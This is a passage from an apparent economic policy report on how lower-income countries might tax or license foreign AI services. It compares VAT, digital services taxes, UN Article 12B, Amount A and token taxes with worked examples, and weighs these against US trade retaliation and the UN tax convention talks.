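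Courts in several countries are still deciding whether training requires permission. In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, the writers who sued failed to produce evidence that AI had harmed their market, which Scaria cites as a warning against assuming such harm. If training is legal without a licence, a parliament can still require payment. Many European countries put a levy on blank discs and copying devices to compensate artists for private copying that the law allows. A similar charge on AI would in effect be a tax, as Scaria says, but it would not depend on winning a copyright case.

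The duty is easier to enforce if it applies to selling AI in the country, wherever the developer trained it. The government can then fine a company's local office or block payments to it. But these penalties can't make a company pay more than the profit it earns there, which is $9 million a year in Country L in the small case.

Privacy is a harder problem for health data, because a few details, such as a birth date, a village and a rare illness, can identify a patient even without a name. Governments can keep the records on their own computers, let approved developers run their software there, and check what leaves. This also lets them charge for each use. The system needs secure computers and skilled staff, which a low-income country may not have. A model trained this way can still memorise individual records, so someone has to test it before release.

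Countries could ask for more if they bargained together, like the two archives that merged. The United States has negotiated its health deals one country at a time. Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda signed, while others resisted over health data and biological resources, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026). A regional bloc could agree on minimum terms before any member starts to negotiate.

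Such a bloc is harder to hold together than a cobalt quota. A cobalt exporter that exceeds its quota can sell only what it mines, but one country that sells a shared dataset can supply every buyer in the world. Joint bargaining therefore works best for data that members hold separately and buyers want in combination, such as disease records from different climates. Members can also share costs. An office of ten lawyers and engineers at $50,000 each would take half of Country L's small-case royalty of $1 million, but only 5% if ten such countries shared the cost.

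## Taxes a country can levy on AI sales and profits

A country that cannot get AI companies to pay for data can still tax what they sell to its people. In the small case, foreign companies sell $30 million of AI a year in Country L and $1 billion in Country M, and 30% of that is profit. Ordinary profit tax collects almost none of that profit. Governments of "market countries", where the customers live, have therefore devised other taxes. Most apply to sales, which a tax office can trace to a country much more easily than profits.

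### Why profit tax misses foreign sellers

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, a fixed place of business such as an office or factory. Governments settled on this rule in the 1920s, when few companies could sell much in a country without a physical presence there. Having customers in the country is not enough, so if a company in Ireland sells chatbot subscriptions to people in Country M, Country M gets no profit tax, however many people subscribe.

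A local office adds little tax revenue. Suppose the company opens a sales office in Country M that costs $2 million a year to run, and the parent company pays the office its costs plus 8%. The office reports a profit of $160,000 and pays $40,000 in tax at 25%. If countries could tax all the profit that foreign companies earn on sales to their people, Country M would collect $75 million a year and Country L would collect $2.3 million.

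Even an AI developer's home country may collect no profit tax from it for now, because a developer that spends more on chips and training than it earns has no profit to tax.

### VAT on imported AI

Value-added tax (VAT) avoids these problems because it taxes consumption where the customer lives. Each business charges VAT on what it sells, deducts the VAT it has paid to its suppliers, and sends the difference to the tax office. The final buyer cannot deduct anything.

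Customs officers collect VAT on physical imports, but chatbot subscriptions do not go through customs. Many governments therefore require foreign sellers to register online, charge consumers VAT and pay it to the tax authority. Business customers usually calculate the VAT on their own imports and deduct it in the same tax return, so the two entries cancel.

VAT at 16%, Kenya's rate, on all AI spending would raise $4.8 million a year in Country L and $160 million in Country M in the small case. In the large case, it would raise $240 million in Country L and $3.2 billion in Country M. Actual receipts would be lower because businesses reclaim the tax. If firms that can reclaim it made half the purchases, receipts would halve. But many small shops cannot reclaim it because they are not registered for VAT, and banks, hospitals and schools often cannot because their services are exempt.

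Most of this money comes from users, not from AI companies' rents. In the earlier example of a $4 monthly plan with 200,000 subscribers in Country L, adding 16% VAT raises the price to $4.64. If 15% of subscribers then leave, the government collects about $1.3 million a year from the other 170,000, while 30,000 people lose a service that was worth at least $4 a month to them. VAT takes some of the seller's rent only if the seller keeps the price at $4 including tax. The seller would then receive $3.45 per user, and its profit on each, after $2 of running costs, would fall from $2 to $1.45.

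Some of the VAT collected on AI subscriptions is not new revenue, because a family that pays for a chatbot may cancel a local streaming service that also charged VAT. Still, a government that exempted foreign sellers from VAT would put its own AI start-ups at a 16% disadvantage.

VAT also raises nothing from free plans, such as OpenAI's free year for Indian users.

### The first AI companies to collect VAT

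Indonesia has published unusually detailed figures on VAT from foreign digital companies. Its Directorate General of Taxes appoints a foreign seller as a VAT collector if, for example, its sales to buyers in Indonesia exceed 600 million rupiah (about $34,000) a year. The directorate says collectors must add 11% to the price and pay the tax to the government by the end of the following month.

In November 2025 Indonesia's tax authority appointed OpenAI to collect VAT (Direktorat Jenderal Pajak, *Pajak Digital Capai RP44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE*, 2025). In April 2026 it removed OpenAI from the list of collectors and added Perplexity (VietnamPlus, *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services*, 2026). It called the change an administrative adjustment and gave no reason. OpenAI's Indonesian customers may still be paying VAT, since another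 company in the OpenAI group could be billing them. In May the authority appointed Kling AI, which generates videos, and PLAUD, which sells AI note-takers (Zatnika, *DGT Appoints Two AI Companies as VAT Collectors for Electronic Commerce*, 2026).

Appointed companies do not always pay. VietnamPlus reports that 232 of the 264 appointed companies had paid by the end of April. By October the list had grown to 280.

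Indonesia's digital VAT brought in 731 billion rupiah in 2020 and 8.44 trillion in 2024. The cumulative total had reached 46.36 trillion by 31 October 2026, according to *Penerimaan Pajak Ekonomi Digital Tembus Rp60,1 Triliun hingga Oktober 2026* (Ariesta, 2026). The last eleven months of that period produced 11.8 trillion rupiah (about $660 million), 29% more than the first eleven months of 2025. That is roughly $2.50 a year per Indonesian.

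This money comes from films, games, advertising and other digital services as well as AI, and the published totals do not separate them. Even in the small case, Country M would collect $1.10 per person from AI alone at Indonesia's 11% rate, which assumes that people there spend a lot on AI by present standards.

Indonesia has also begun to rely less on sellers. Since 20 July 2026, a regulation has let an appointed administrator file the VAT return for cross-border digital sales, according to PwC's *VAT collection procedures for cross-border digital transactions*. If the administrator pays too much, the tax authority credits the excess against later VAT instead of refunding it.

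### Taxes on gross revenue

A digital services tax is a percentage of a large company's gross revenue from users in the country, and the company calculates and pays it. In the small case, a 3% tax would raise $0.9 million for Country L and $30 million for Country M.

Many of these taxes predate chatbots and may not cover them. France's applies mainly to targeted advertising and to platforms that let users interact with each other, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that prefers VAT. A chatbot subscription is probably neither. France also exempts companies with less than €25 million of taxable revenue there. If Country L copied that threshold, it would exempt nearly every AI company, because its people spend only $30 million on foreign AI in total.

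Kenya's definition is much wider. It covers software, subscription media, data management and search engines, and the tax commissioner may add anything else, according to the Kenya Revenue Authority's *Taxing the Digital Economy in Kenya*.

Companies cannot deduct their costs before paying a tax on revenue, so the tax takes a larger share of profit when margins are low. A 3% tax takes 10% of the profit of a company with a 30% margin and 60% of the profit of one with a 5% margin. Companies that are losing money also pay. The tax can also apply twice to the same service. Suppose a foreign company sells an app for $100 and pays a foreign model developer $60 to run it. If both owe 3%, the government collects $3 from the first and $1.80 from the second, or $4.80 in total. A call centre in Country M that uses the app to serve clients abroad could reclaim VAT on it but cannot reclaim any of this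 tax.

Customers collect a withholding tax by deducting it from what they pay the seller. At a 4% rate, a business in Country M that owes a foreign AI company $1,000 would pay the company $960 and send $40 to its own tax office. Article 12B, which the United Nations (UN) added to its model tax treaty in 2021, allows such a tax on "automated digital services", meaning online services that need little human involvement from the seller. The UN's commentary suggests a rate of 3% or 4%. At 4%, Country L would collect $1.2 million and Country M $40 million.

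Actual revenue would probably be lower, because Article 12B also lets the company choose to be taxed on its profits. The market country then applies the company's profit margin on digital services to its local sales, counts 30% of the result as taxable profit, and taxes that at its ordinary rate. With a 30% margin and a 25% tax rate, the tax is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.25, or 2.25% of sales, which would give Country L about $0.7 million and Country M $22.5 million. At that tax rate, any company with a margin below about 53% would pay less this way than at 4%, and a company with a loss would owe nothing.

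The tax is also hard to collect from households, because few people will fill in a tax form for a $4 subscription. Banks or card companies would have to deduct it for them. The article also has no effect until two countries include it in their treaty and the market country passes a law to impose the tax.

Some countries have instead changed the definition of a taxable presence. Under "significant economic presence" rules, a foreign company with enough sales or users in a country owes profit tax there even if it has no office. Tax officials usually assume that profit is a fixed share of sales instead of calculating it, so the tax is in effect a tax on revenue. Kenya replaced its digital services tax with such a rule in December 2024. It treats 10% of a company's Kenyan sales as profit and taxes that at 30%, which comes to 3% of sales. Nigeria has assumed a 20% profit, which makes the tax 6%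 of sales.

In the example, Kenya's version would raise as much as the 3% digital services tax, and Nigeria's would raise twice as much. But a tax treaty that requires a permanent establishment overrides the domestic rule. The United States has no income tax treaty with Kenya or Nigeria, so no such treaty protects an American company that sells there directly. The company may still be able to avoid the tax by selling through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with Kenya or Nigeria.

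### What Kenya, India and Nigeria have collected

Kenya charged its digital services tax at 1.5% of sales before VAT, according to the Kenya Revenue Authority. In the 2022/23 financial year, the government collected 5.3 billion shillings (about $41 million) from the digital economy, three times as much as a year earlier (Kenya Revenue Authority, *Annual Revenue Performance FY 2022/2023*, 2023). That is equal to about 0.2% of the 2.844 trillion shillings that Kenya raised from all taxes in 2025/26 (Ngugi, *Biggest Taxpayers Remain a Small Group of Formal Businesses, KRA Data Shows*, 2026).

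Foreign companies pay only part of the tax collected on digital business. By the end of August 2025 Kenya had collected 2.3 billion shillings ($18 million) from 454 foreign digital companies, or about $39,000 each on average, according to Mwanaspoti's *KRA nets Sh2.3bn from tech giants without local units*. A handful of large companies probably paid most of it, so a small country can get most of the available money by registering a few sellers.

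India's equalisation levy had two parts. From 2016, Indian advertisers withheld 6% of their payments to foreign companies for online advertising, and from 2020, foreign online sellers paid 2% of their Indian sales. In its best years the levy raised roughly 40 billion rupees (about $500 million), or about 35 cents per Indian. India abolished the 2% charge in August 2024 and the 6% charge in April 2025, amid pressure from the United States. By comparison, the 3% tax would raise 30 cents per person in Country M from AI alone.

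Nigeria has reported far more tax from foreign digital companies, but its figure seems to include shipping lines, building contractors and other foreign companies outside the digital sector. In December 2024 the country's information technology agency said that foreign digital companies such as Google, Microsoft and TikTok had paid 2.55 trillion naira (over $1.5 billion) in the first half of that year. That is almost exactly the total that the national statistics office recorded for company income tax and VAT from all foreign payers in those six months.

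Indonesia's headline total also overstates what a finance ministry could expect from AI taxes. Of the 60.1 trillion rupiah that Ariesta reports for the digital economy, almost 14 trillion came from taxes on crypto-assets, online lending and government purchasing.

### Who bears a tax on revenue

A company that owes a tax on its revenue can accept less profit or raise its price. Its choice depends largely on its costs and competition. Suppose demand for an AI subscription falls steadily as the price rises and reaches zero at $40 a month. A company without rivals that spends $2 a month on each user earns the most by charging $21. A 3% tax on revenue raises its most profitable price to $21.03, so it owes 63 cents a month per user and passes on 3 cents. EconoFact's *The US* raises the possibility that companies such as Google and Facebook would also pass on little of a tax, because they can serve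 another customer at little extra cost.

AI costs more to run than a search engine, especially when it works through long tasks. If serving each user costs $12 a month, the company's most profitable price is $26 without the tax and $26.19 with it, so users pay about a quarter of the tax. If competition has already pushed the price down to the $20 it costs to serve each user, the company has no profit to cover the tax, and the price rises by the full 62 cents.

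Companies with great market power have nevertheless passed these taxes on to their customers. Google added a 2% fee to British advertisers' invoices and a 5% fee to Austrian ones, matching each country's tax rate, according to IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*. Amazon raised several of the fees it charges British sellers by 2%.

*Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) found that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax, and sellers then largely passed the increase on to shoppers. An earlier version estimated that fees rose by only about half the tax on average, so the exact share is uncertain. *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) studied two other increases in Amazon's fees and found that only about 45% reached consumers, with sellers bearing more of the cost. Whether shoppers or sellers pay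 hardly matters for a country trying to tax Amazon's profits, because many of the sellers are its residents too.

The pattern is similar for online betting, where companies can also serve a country without an office there. *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024) found that betting companies passed on about 70% of a 5% tax within a year and about 80% after that. The tax still raised considerable revenue, even from companies outside the country's jurisdiction.

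Trade data suggest that companies pass at least some of a digital services tax on to their customers. *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (2026) cites a finding by Hebous and colleagues that countries import fewer digital services, relative to other services, after adopting such a tax. If companies had absorbed the tax, customers would have had little reason to buy less.

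None of these studies covers AI. A company that charges the same dollar price everywhere may not bother to change it for Country L, but it can easily add the tax as a separate line on the invoice, as Google has done. If AI companies passed on 80% of the 3% tax, Country M's own residents would pay $24 million of the $30 million and foreign companies would pay $6 million. The government would still have $30 million to spend, but the country as a whole would gain only $6 million, or 2% of the $300 million profit the companies earn there.

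### Amount A, the formula nobody uses

Amount A was an attempt to tax the profit itself. More than 130 countries backed the plan in October 2021 in talks led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It would cover companies with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. A quarter of the profit above that margin would become taxable in the countries where the customers are, in proportion to sales, even if the company had no office there. A market country's revenue from one company would be:

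tax = local sales × (profit margin − 10%) × 25% × local tax rate

With a 30% margin and a 25% tax rate, this comes to 1.25% of local sales. In the small case, Country L would get about $0.4 million and Country M $12.5 million. In the large case, Country L would get about $19 million and Country M $250 million.

Unlike a tax on revenue, Amount A would give companies little reason to raise prices, since the price that earns the most profit before the tax usually earns the most after it. Nearly all of Country M's $12.5 million would therefore come from the companies' owners. If companies passed on 80% of the 3% digital services tax to customers, only $6 million would come from owners. If they passed on less than about 58%, owners would pay more under the digital services tax than under Amount A.

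Countries joining Amount A would have had to give up their digital services taxes. Kenya and Nigeria stayed out of the 2021 agreement. Nigerian officials objected that most multinationals operating in their country were too small to meet the thresholds. Several AI developers might also fall short, at least while they make losses. Nvidia's profits are far above the threshold, but it sells mainly to owners of data centres, few of whom are in poorer countries.

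Negotiators published a draft treaty in October 2023, but it has never entered into force. At least 30 countries that are together home to a set share of the largest companies must ratify it first, and they cannot reach that share without the United States.

### The yields compared

The table assumes that taxes do not change what people buy. The last line shows what an ordinary 25% profit tax would raise if it applied to all the profit on local sales.

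| Tax | Share of AI sales | Country L, small case | Country M, small case | Country L, large case | Country M, large case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT at 16%, before businesses reclaim | 16% | $4.8 million | $160 million | $240 million | $3.2 billion |
| Digital services tax at 3%, or Kenya's presence tax | 3% | $0.9 million | $30 million | $45 million | $600 million |
| Article 12B at 4% | 4% | $1.2 million | $40 million | $60 million | $800 million |
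| Article 12B, if companies choose to pay on profits | 2.25% | $0.7 million | $22.5 million | $34 million | $450 million |
| Amount A | 1.25% | $0.4 million | $12.5 million | $19 million | $250 million |
| Full profit tax at 25% | 7.5% | $2.3 million | $75 million | $113 million | $1.5 billion |

A government can combine VAT with one of the other taxes. In the small case, VAT and a 3% digital services tax would together raise at most $5.7 million for Country L, about 0.1% of its government's $6 billion budget. In the large case, they would raise $285 million, nearly 5% of the budget.

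VAT raises the most revenue but takes the least from AI companies' profits. Amount A would capture about 4% of the profit on Country M's spending, compared with 25% for the full profit tax. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) measures a government's share of AI income by adding up what it gets from AI through taxes, royalties and public assets, subtracting its subsidies to AI, and dividing the result by the income that AI's owners earn. In Nayebi's model of the American economy, AI must make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as before to fund a large universal payment if this share is about 15%, but only 3.2 times if it is 33%.

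Nayebi also points out that competition can shrink the rent available to tax. Suppose rivals cut the AI industry's margin from 30% to 10% while its costs and output stay the same. Country M's people would then pay $778 million instead of $1 billion for the same AI. Amount A revenue would fall from $12.5 million to zero, and VAT receipts would fall from $160 million to $124 million. But users would save $222 million before tax, far more than the government would lose, so a government should not protect a monopoly in order to keep taxing it.

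### The token tax

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) proposed an AI tax that would add a percentage to the price of the tokens a customer buys. At a rate of 10%, the AI company would pay 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, wherever the data centre is. Companies with revenue below a set threshold would be exempt, as would AI sales between businesses.

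At 10%, the tax would raise $3 million in Country L and $100 million in Country M if it applied to all AI spending, or half as much if businesses made half the purchases. The tax is very similar to VAT, which is also a percentage of the price and applies to final customers where they live. Country M could raise about the same amount by increasing its VAT on AI from 16% to 26%, using the forms and registered sellers it already has.

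Irwin and colleagues focus mostly on the risk that companies will report too few tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, and many models produce hidden reasoning tokens that users never see. They propose that cloud companies check the counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard oil prices to tax its oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps.

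A tax office rarely needs token counts to collect a percentage tax, because it can work from the amount that customers paid. Token counts matter when a company sells AI as part of a bundle, such as a $20 plan that also includes storage, or when the tax is a fixed sum per token.

Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax is a steadier source of revenue than a tax on computing operations. If a developer halves the computation needed to produce an answer, revenue from a computation tax falls by half, while the number of tokens stays the same. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so revenue per token falls with the price. When ChatGPT-level output cost $20 per million tokens, a 10% tax would have raised $2. At $0.07, it would raise less than a cent. A fixed tax of $2 per million tokens would prevent this, but it would make the $0.07 output almost 30 times as expensive.

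A fixed tax per token could also penalise people for their language, because models often need more tokens for the same sentence in languages with little training text. If a sentence in Hausa takes twice as many tokens as its English translation, the Hausa speaker pays twice the tax. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates by language to correct this, but the tax office would then have another set of figures to keep up to date.

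A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines buys no tokens, so it owes no tax on them. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced GPUs to find such companies. Country L would have little reason to want such a register, since a tax that doesn't cover free models encourages people to use them.

A token tax would be harder for a small country to enforce because the proposal relies on records held by cloud companies, and most large cloud companies are American or Chinese. Irwin and colleagues expect the United States or China to try to block token taxes, and they suggest that groups of countries introduce them together.

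A tax on computation would be even less useful to Country L, because most of the computing happens abroad. This matters more if AI becomes much more capable. Growiec and colleagues expect that, once AI can do all essential work, income will increasingly go to the owners of physical capital such as compute and robots. They think the most promising way to reduce inequality is to share that income through taxes or public ownership. A country that imports its AI has little of this capital within its borders, so it can tax only what its people buy unless it also owns part of the industry abroad.

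## Trade pressure and tax treaties

A country may have the legal right to tax AI sales and still decide against it. Most of the sellers are American, and the US government regards taxes aimed at them as an unfair burden on its companies. It can respond with tariffs on any of the country's exports, so a tax on AI may end up hurting unrelated industries such as garment manufacturing.

### How the United States retaliates

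Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 is the main legal tool. The US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates a foreign government's policy, requests talks with that government and collects comments from companies. If the USTR finds that the policy is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, it can put tariffs on a list of the country's goods. It can also announce the tariffs and suspend them while talks continue.

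The USTR first used this tool against a digital services tax in 2019, after France began taxing large digital companies at 3% of revenue. It then investigated ten other governments, including those of India, Indonesia, Brazil and Turkey. By mid-2021 it had approved 25% tariffs on goods from France, India and five other countries, but it suspended all of them before collecting anything. The USTR expected India's levy to cost American companies up to $55 million a year and aimed for tariffs on Indian goods to raise a similar amount.

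Recent threats are much larger. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne over the same 3% tax, according to 冯 (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. He also threatened a 100% tariff on imports from any European Union country planning a new digital services tax (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, a day after the European Commission fined Google €890 million under EU digital competition rules, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). A trade specialist interviewed by 冯 said that such retaliation often hits exporters who have nothing to do with technology.

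The United States also uses Section 301 for disputes unrelated to digital taxes. On 24 July 2026 it put tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies, officially because of forced labour, to replace an expiring global tariff. In November the USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies also justified action. The United States has so many grounds for changing a country's tariff that a finance minister cannot know in advance what a digital tax would cost.

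### What trade partners promised

Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States on 26 October 2025. Malaysia promised not to introduce a digital services tax, or anything like one, that treats American companies worse than others "in law or in fact", according to the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Cambodia made the same promise, according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia*. Both countries accepted the same restriction on VAT.

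The words "in fact" widen the promise considerably. A tax on companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million applies regardless of nationality, but if nearly all the companies that pay it are American, the United States can call it discriminatory. A tax that local companies pay at the same rate is much easier to defend. Malaysia can probably keep its 8% service tax on imported digital services because local providers charge it too.

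By March 2026 the United States had signed agreements of this type with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, according to Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026). It had framework agreements with nine more partners, including India, Thailand and Viet Nam. Indonesia had already promised in July 2025 to remove its customs tariff lines for intangible products such as software.

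The agreements do not take effect on signing. Malaysia's takes effect 60 days after the two governments certify in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, and Cambodia's takes effect on the date of the later of the two governments' notices. It is unclear whether either pair of governments has completed these steps. Indonesia's agreement takes effect 90 days after the exchange of notices and had no starting date when the text came out, according to *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia* (Ringel and Crosswy, 2026).

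On 20 February 2026, the day Ringel and Crosswy wrote, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under emergency powers. Trading partners had made their promises to get those tariffs reduced. Malaysia can leave its agreement with 180 days' notice, and staying in gives it little protection, since the agreement lets the United States impose additional tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, import surges or threats to US security.

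### Countries that gave up their taxes and countries that kept them

The first payments of Canada's 3% digital services tax, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. The independent Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated in 2023 that the tax would raise about C$7.2 billion over five years. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later. The talks resumed, but on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%.

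India abolished the last part of its equalisation levy in April 2025. By the end of August, most of its exports to the United States faced a 50% tariff, half of it because India was buying Russian oil. Pakistan introduced a 5% tax on foreign digital sellers in July 2025 and exempted them within a month, just before a trade deal set the US tariff on Pakistani goods at 19% instead of the 29% Trump had announced in April.

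The United Kingdom kept its 2% digital services tax, which raises about £800 million a year, and still got a 10% US tariff rate, one of the lowest. France also kept its tax but was threatened with tariffs on its wine.

Digital taxes did not decide these tariff rates by themselves. The United States buys far more from Canada and India than it sells to them, while its goods trade with Britain is roughly balanced. Pakistan may have gained something by giving way, but its deal also covered other matters, including oil. Removing the tax resolved only one of several American complaints.

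### What Malaysia would risk

In the October 2025 agreement, the United States kept a 19% tariff on Malaysian goods but exempted some products, according to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The exempt goods were worth about $5.2 billion, or 12% of Malaysia's exports, according to *US reach agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia on reciprocal trade* (2025) from Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade. The 12% must refer to exports to the United States, which would total about $43 billion and leave $38 billion subject to the tariff. By July 2026 Malaysia's rate had fallen to 10%, but it depended on promised reforms against forced labour, and another investigation threatened to raise it, according to Yusof's *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026).

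Malaysia's GDP is about $420 billion, close to Country M's. The table assumes that Malaysians spend the same share of GDP on foreign AI as people in Country M, and that sellers pass 80% of a 3% tax on to their customers.

| | Small case | Large case |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian spending on foreign AI | $1.05 billion | $21 billion |
| Yield of a 3% tax | $32 million | $630 million |
| Part of the tax that foreign companies bear | $6 million | $126 million |
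| Extra US duty if the tariff rises by one point | $380 million | $380 million |
| Extra US duty if the tariff returns from 10% to 19% | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |

American importers pay the duty, but they can pass part of it on to their suppliers by demanding lower prices. If Malaysian exporters bear a fifth of the duty, one extra percentage point costs them $76 million a year, more than twice what the tax raises in the small case. Nine extra points cost them about $690 million, more than the tax raises even in the large case. Exporters would lose more if orders moved to other countries.

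A one-point increase would be worth accepting in the large case if the government cared only about its budget. It looks worse for the country as a whole, because Malaysians would pay most of the $630 million. The treasury would also gain the tax revenue at the expense of electronics factories, which would lose sales.

A poorer country that exports less would lose less from higher duties, but its tax would also raise less. If Country L sold $500 million of clothes a year to the United States and its factories bore a fifth of the duty, each extra percentage point of duty would cost them $1 million a year. Its 3% tax on AI would raise $0.9 million in the small case.

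### The OECD deal and the minimum tax

Amount A, which would have replaced digital services taxes, cannot take effect without American ratification. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had "no force or effect" in the United States.

The other half of the 2021 deal was a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, which many countries have adopted. If a company pays only 5% on its profits in one country, its home country can collect the other ten percentage points. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company has staff and assets can. In 2025 the US Congress considered a punitive tax on investors from countries that applied these rules to American companies. Congress dropped the proposal after the Group of Seven rich democracies promised to exempt those companies. In January 2026 more than 145 countries agreed to exempt multinationals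 with American parent companies from both charges.

A host country may still charge its own minimum tax on profits that an American company reports there. But a data centre might owe nothing, because companies first subtract a percentage of the value of their local assets (7.4% in 2026) and payroll. In the earlier 100-megawatt example, the local company reports a profit of $113 million if it owns the chips. Even with the chips half depreciated, it would have about $2.25 billion of assets and could subtract about $167 million, which leaves no profit to tax.

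Countries that only buy AI therefore lose very little from the American exemption, because a country where a company has customers but no staff or assets would have received no share of the extra charge anyway.

### Customs duties on downloads

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed the agreement. India, Indonesia and South Africa often objected that the ban cost developing countries revenue as films, books and software moved online. In 2024 ministers extended it until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. They met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but did not agree on another extension, leaving the matter to negotiators in Geneva.

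The United States has sought the same promise in its bilateral deals. Malaysia agreed not to charge such duties and to support a permanent WTO ban, and Cambodia agreed to support one "immediately and unconditionally". Even if the WTO failed to renew the ban, these countries would therefore have little freedom to charge the duties once their agreements take effect.

Countries that give up customs duties on electronic transmissions may not lose much revenue. A 10% duty on foreign AI would raise $100 million for Country M in the small case, but the government would have to collect it through registered foreign sellers, as it does VAT. It could raise the same sum by increasing VAT. Malaysia's agreement expressly allows internal taxes on electronic transmissions if they respect WTO rules on equal treatment.

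Those rules restrict more than customs duties. A 2025 study of Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa by Banga, Beyleveld and Munu found that trade rules also limit how African countries can use VAT, corporate income tax and digital services taxes, according to the International Centre for Tax and Development's *UN Tax Convention reading list part 2*. For example, if a country has promised equal treatment for foreign computer services, a tax that only foreign sellers pay may break that promise.

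### The UN tax convention

After the OECD deal stalled, developing countries put more effort into negotiations at the United Nations, where each country has one vote. Nigeria and the 54-country African Group had begun the push in 2022. Only eight countries voted against the terms of reference: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States has since left the talks and says it will reject the result, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026).

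Negotiators are working on a framework convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes. The sixth of nine sessions opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Three more will follow in 2027, and the texts are due at the General Assembly that September.

The convention's Article 5 covers which countries may tax what. Under the July 2026 draft, taxing rights would reflect each country's "real economic contribution", including where "users or data are located", even if the company has no physical presence there. That principle would suit countries that supply AI companies with customers and data, but countries would only have to "explore and pursue cooperative approaches" to carry it out. An earlier draft had required them to renegotiate tax treaties that conflicted with the article, and the African Group wants that requirement restored.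 The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* says the revised draft of 16 November met some governments' demands but left several of the most important questions open.

The services protocol matters more for AI because it contains taxing rules. ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* analyses the draft of 20 July. A country could tax automated digital services if the payment or the user data came from there, or if the end users were there. The country could take a percentage of the payment, or the company could choose to pay tax on its profit instead. The draft leaves the maximum percentage blank and doesn't yet settle whether the protocol would override existing tax treaties.

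In August, Italy, France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Japan and others objected to taxing gross payments, saying this could tax the same income twice and raise the cost of services. The African Group replied that its members cannot realistically audit the profits of companies without local offices. European countries also wanted each government to choose which of its treaties the protocol would change. Ghana objected that little of the protocol would remain if its main rules were optional.

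The African Group asked negotiators to name AI services explicitly. The draft covers services that need "minimal human involvement", and the group proposed "no or minimal involvement" so that the definition would clearly include autonomous AI. Kenya wanted a catch-all clause for any other online service. Russia supported mentioning AI, while the United Arab Emirates thought the definition was already too broad, according to the *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) by Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that supports the convention.

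Negotiators aim for consensus but can adopt a protocol by a simple majority. Several European delegates sat out part of an August session to protest how the draft was produced. The African Group was also unhappy with it, though less so. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called the session a procedural gain for African negotiators but not a breakthrough.

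More than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions also have doubts and have asked for clauses ensuring that joining would not tie countries to the present treaty system, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026).

### What a treaty could do without the United States

An American AI company may bill its foreign customers through a subsidiary in Ireland, Singapore or the United Kingdom. If Country M has a tax treaty with Ireland, that treaty determines whether Country M can tax payments to the Irish subsidiary. A UN protocol that Ireland joined could change this without American consent if it overrode older treaties.

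Ireland has reason not to join the protocol. Suppose a company's Irish subsidiary sells $1,000 of AI in Country M at a profit of $300 and owes Ireland 15% of that profit, or $45. Country M then withholds 4% of the payment, or $40. Without a treaty that requires Ireland to deduct the foreign tax from its own, the company pays $85 in total. With such a treaty, it pays $45, with $40 going to Country M and $5 to Ireland. The company then has less reason to raise its price, but Ireland loses nearly all its tax revenue from the sale. A majority vote to adopt the protocol cannot solve this, because each country decides for itself whether to join.

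The gains would also differ between poorer countries. According to ICTD, tax treaties cover 76% of the cross-border services that lower-middle-income countries import but only 11% of those that low-income countries import. Country M would therefore gain mainly if the protocol replaced its existing treaties. Country L can probably tax most foreign sellers already. Under the protocol, the seller's home country would credit Country L's taxes, but Country L would have to accept the protocol's maximum rates, including on digital services taxes.

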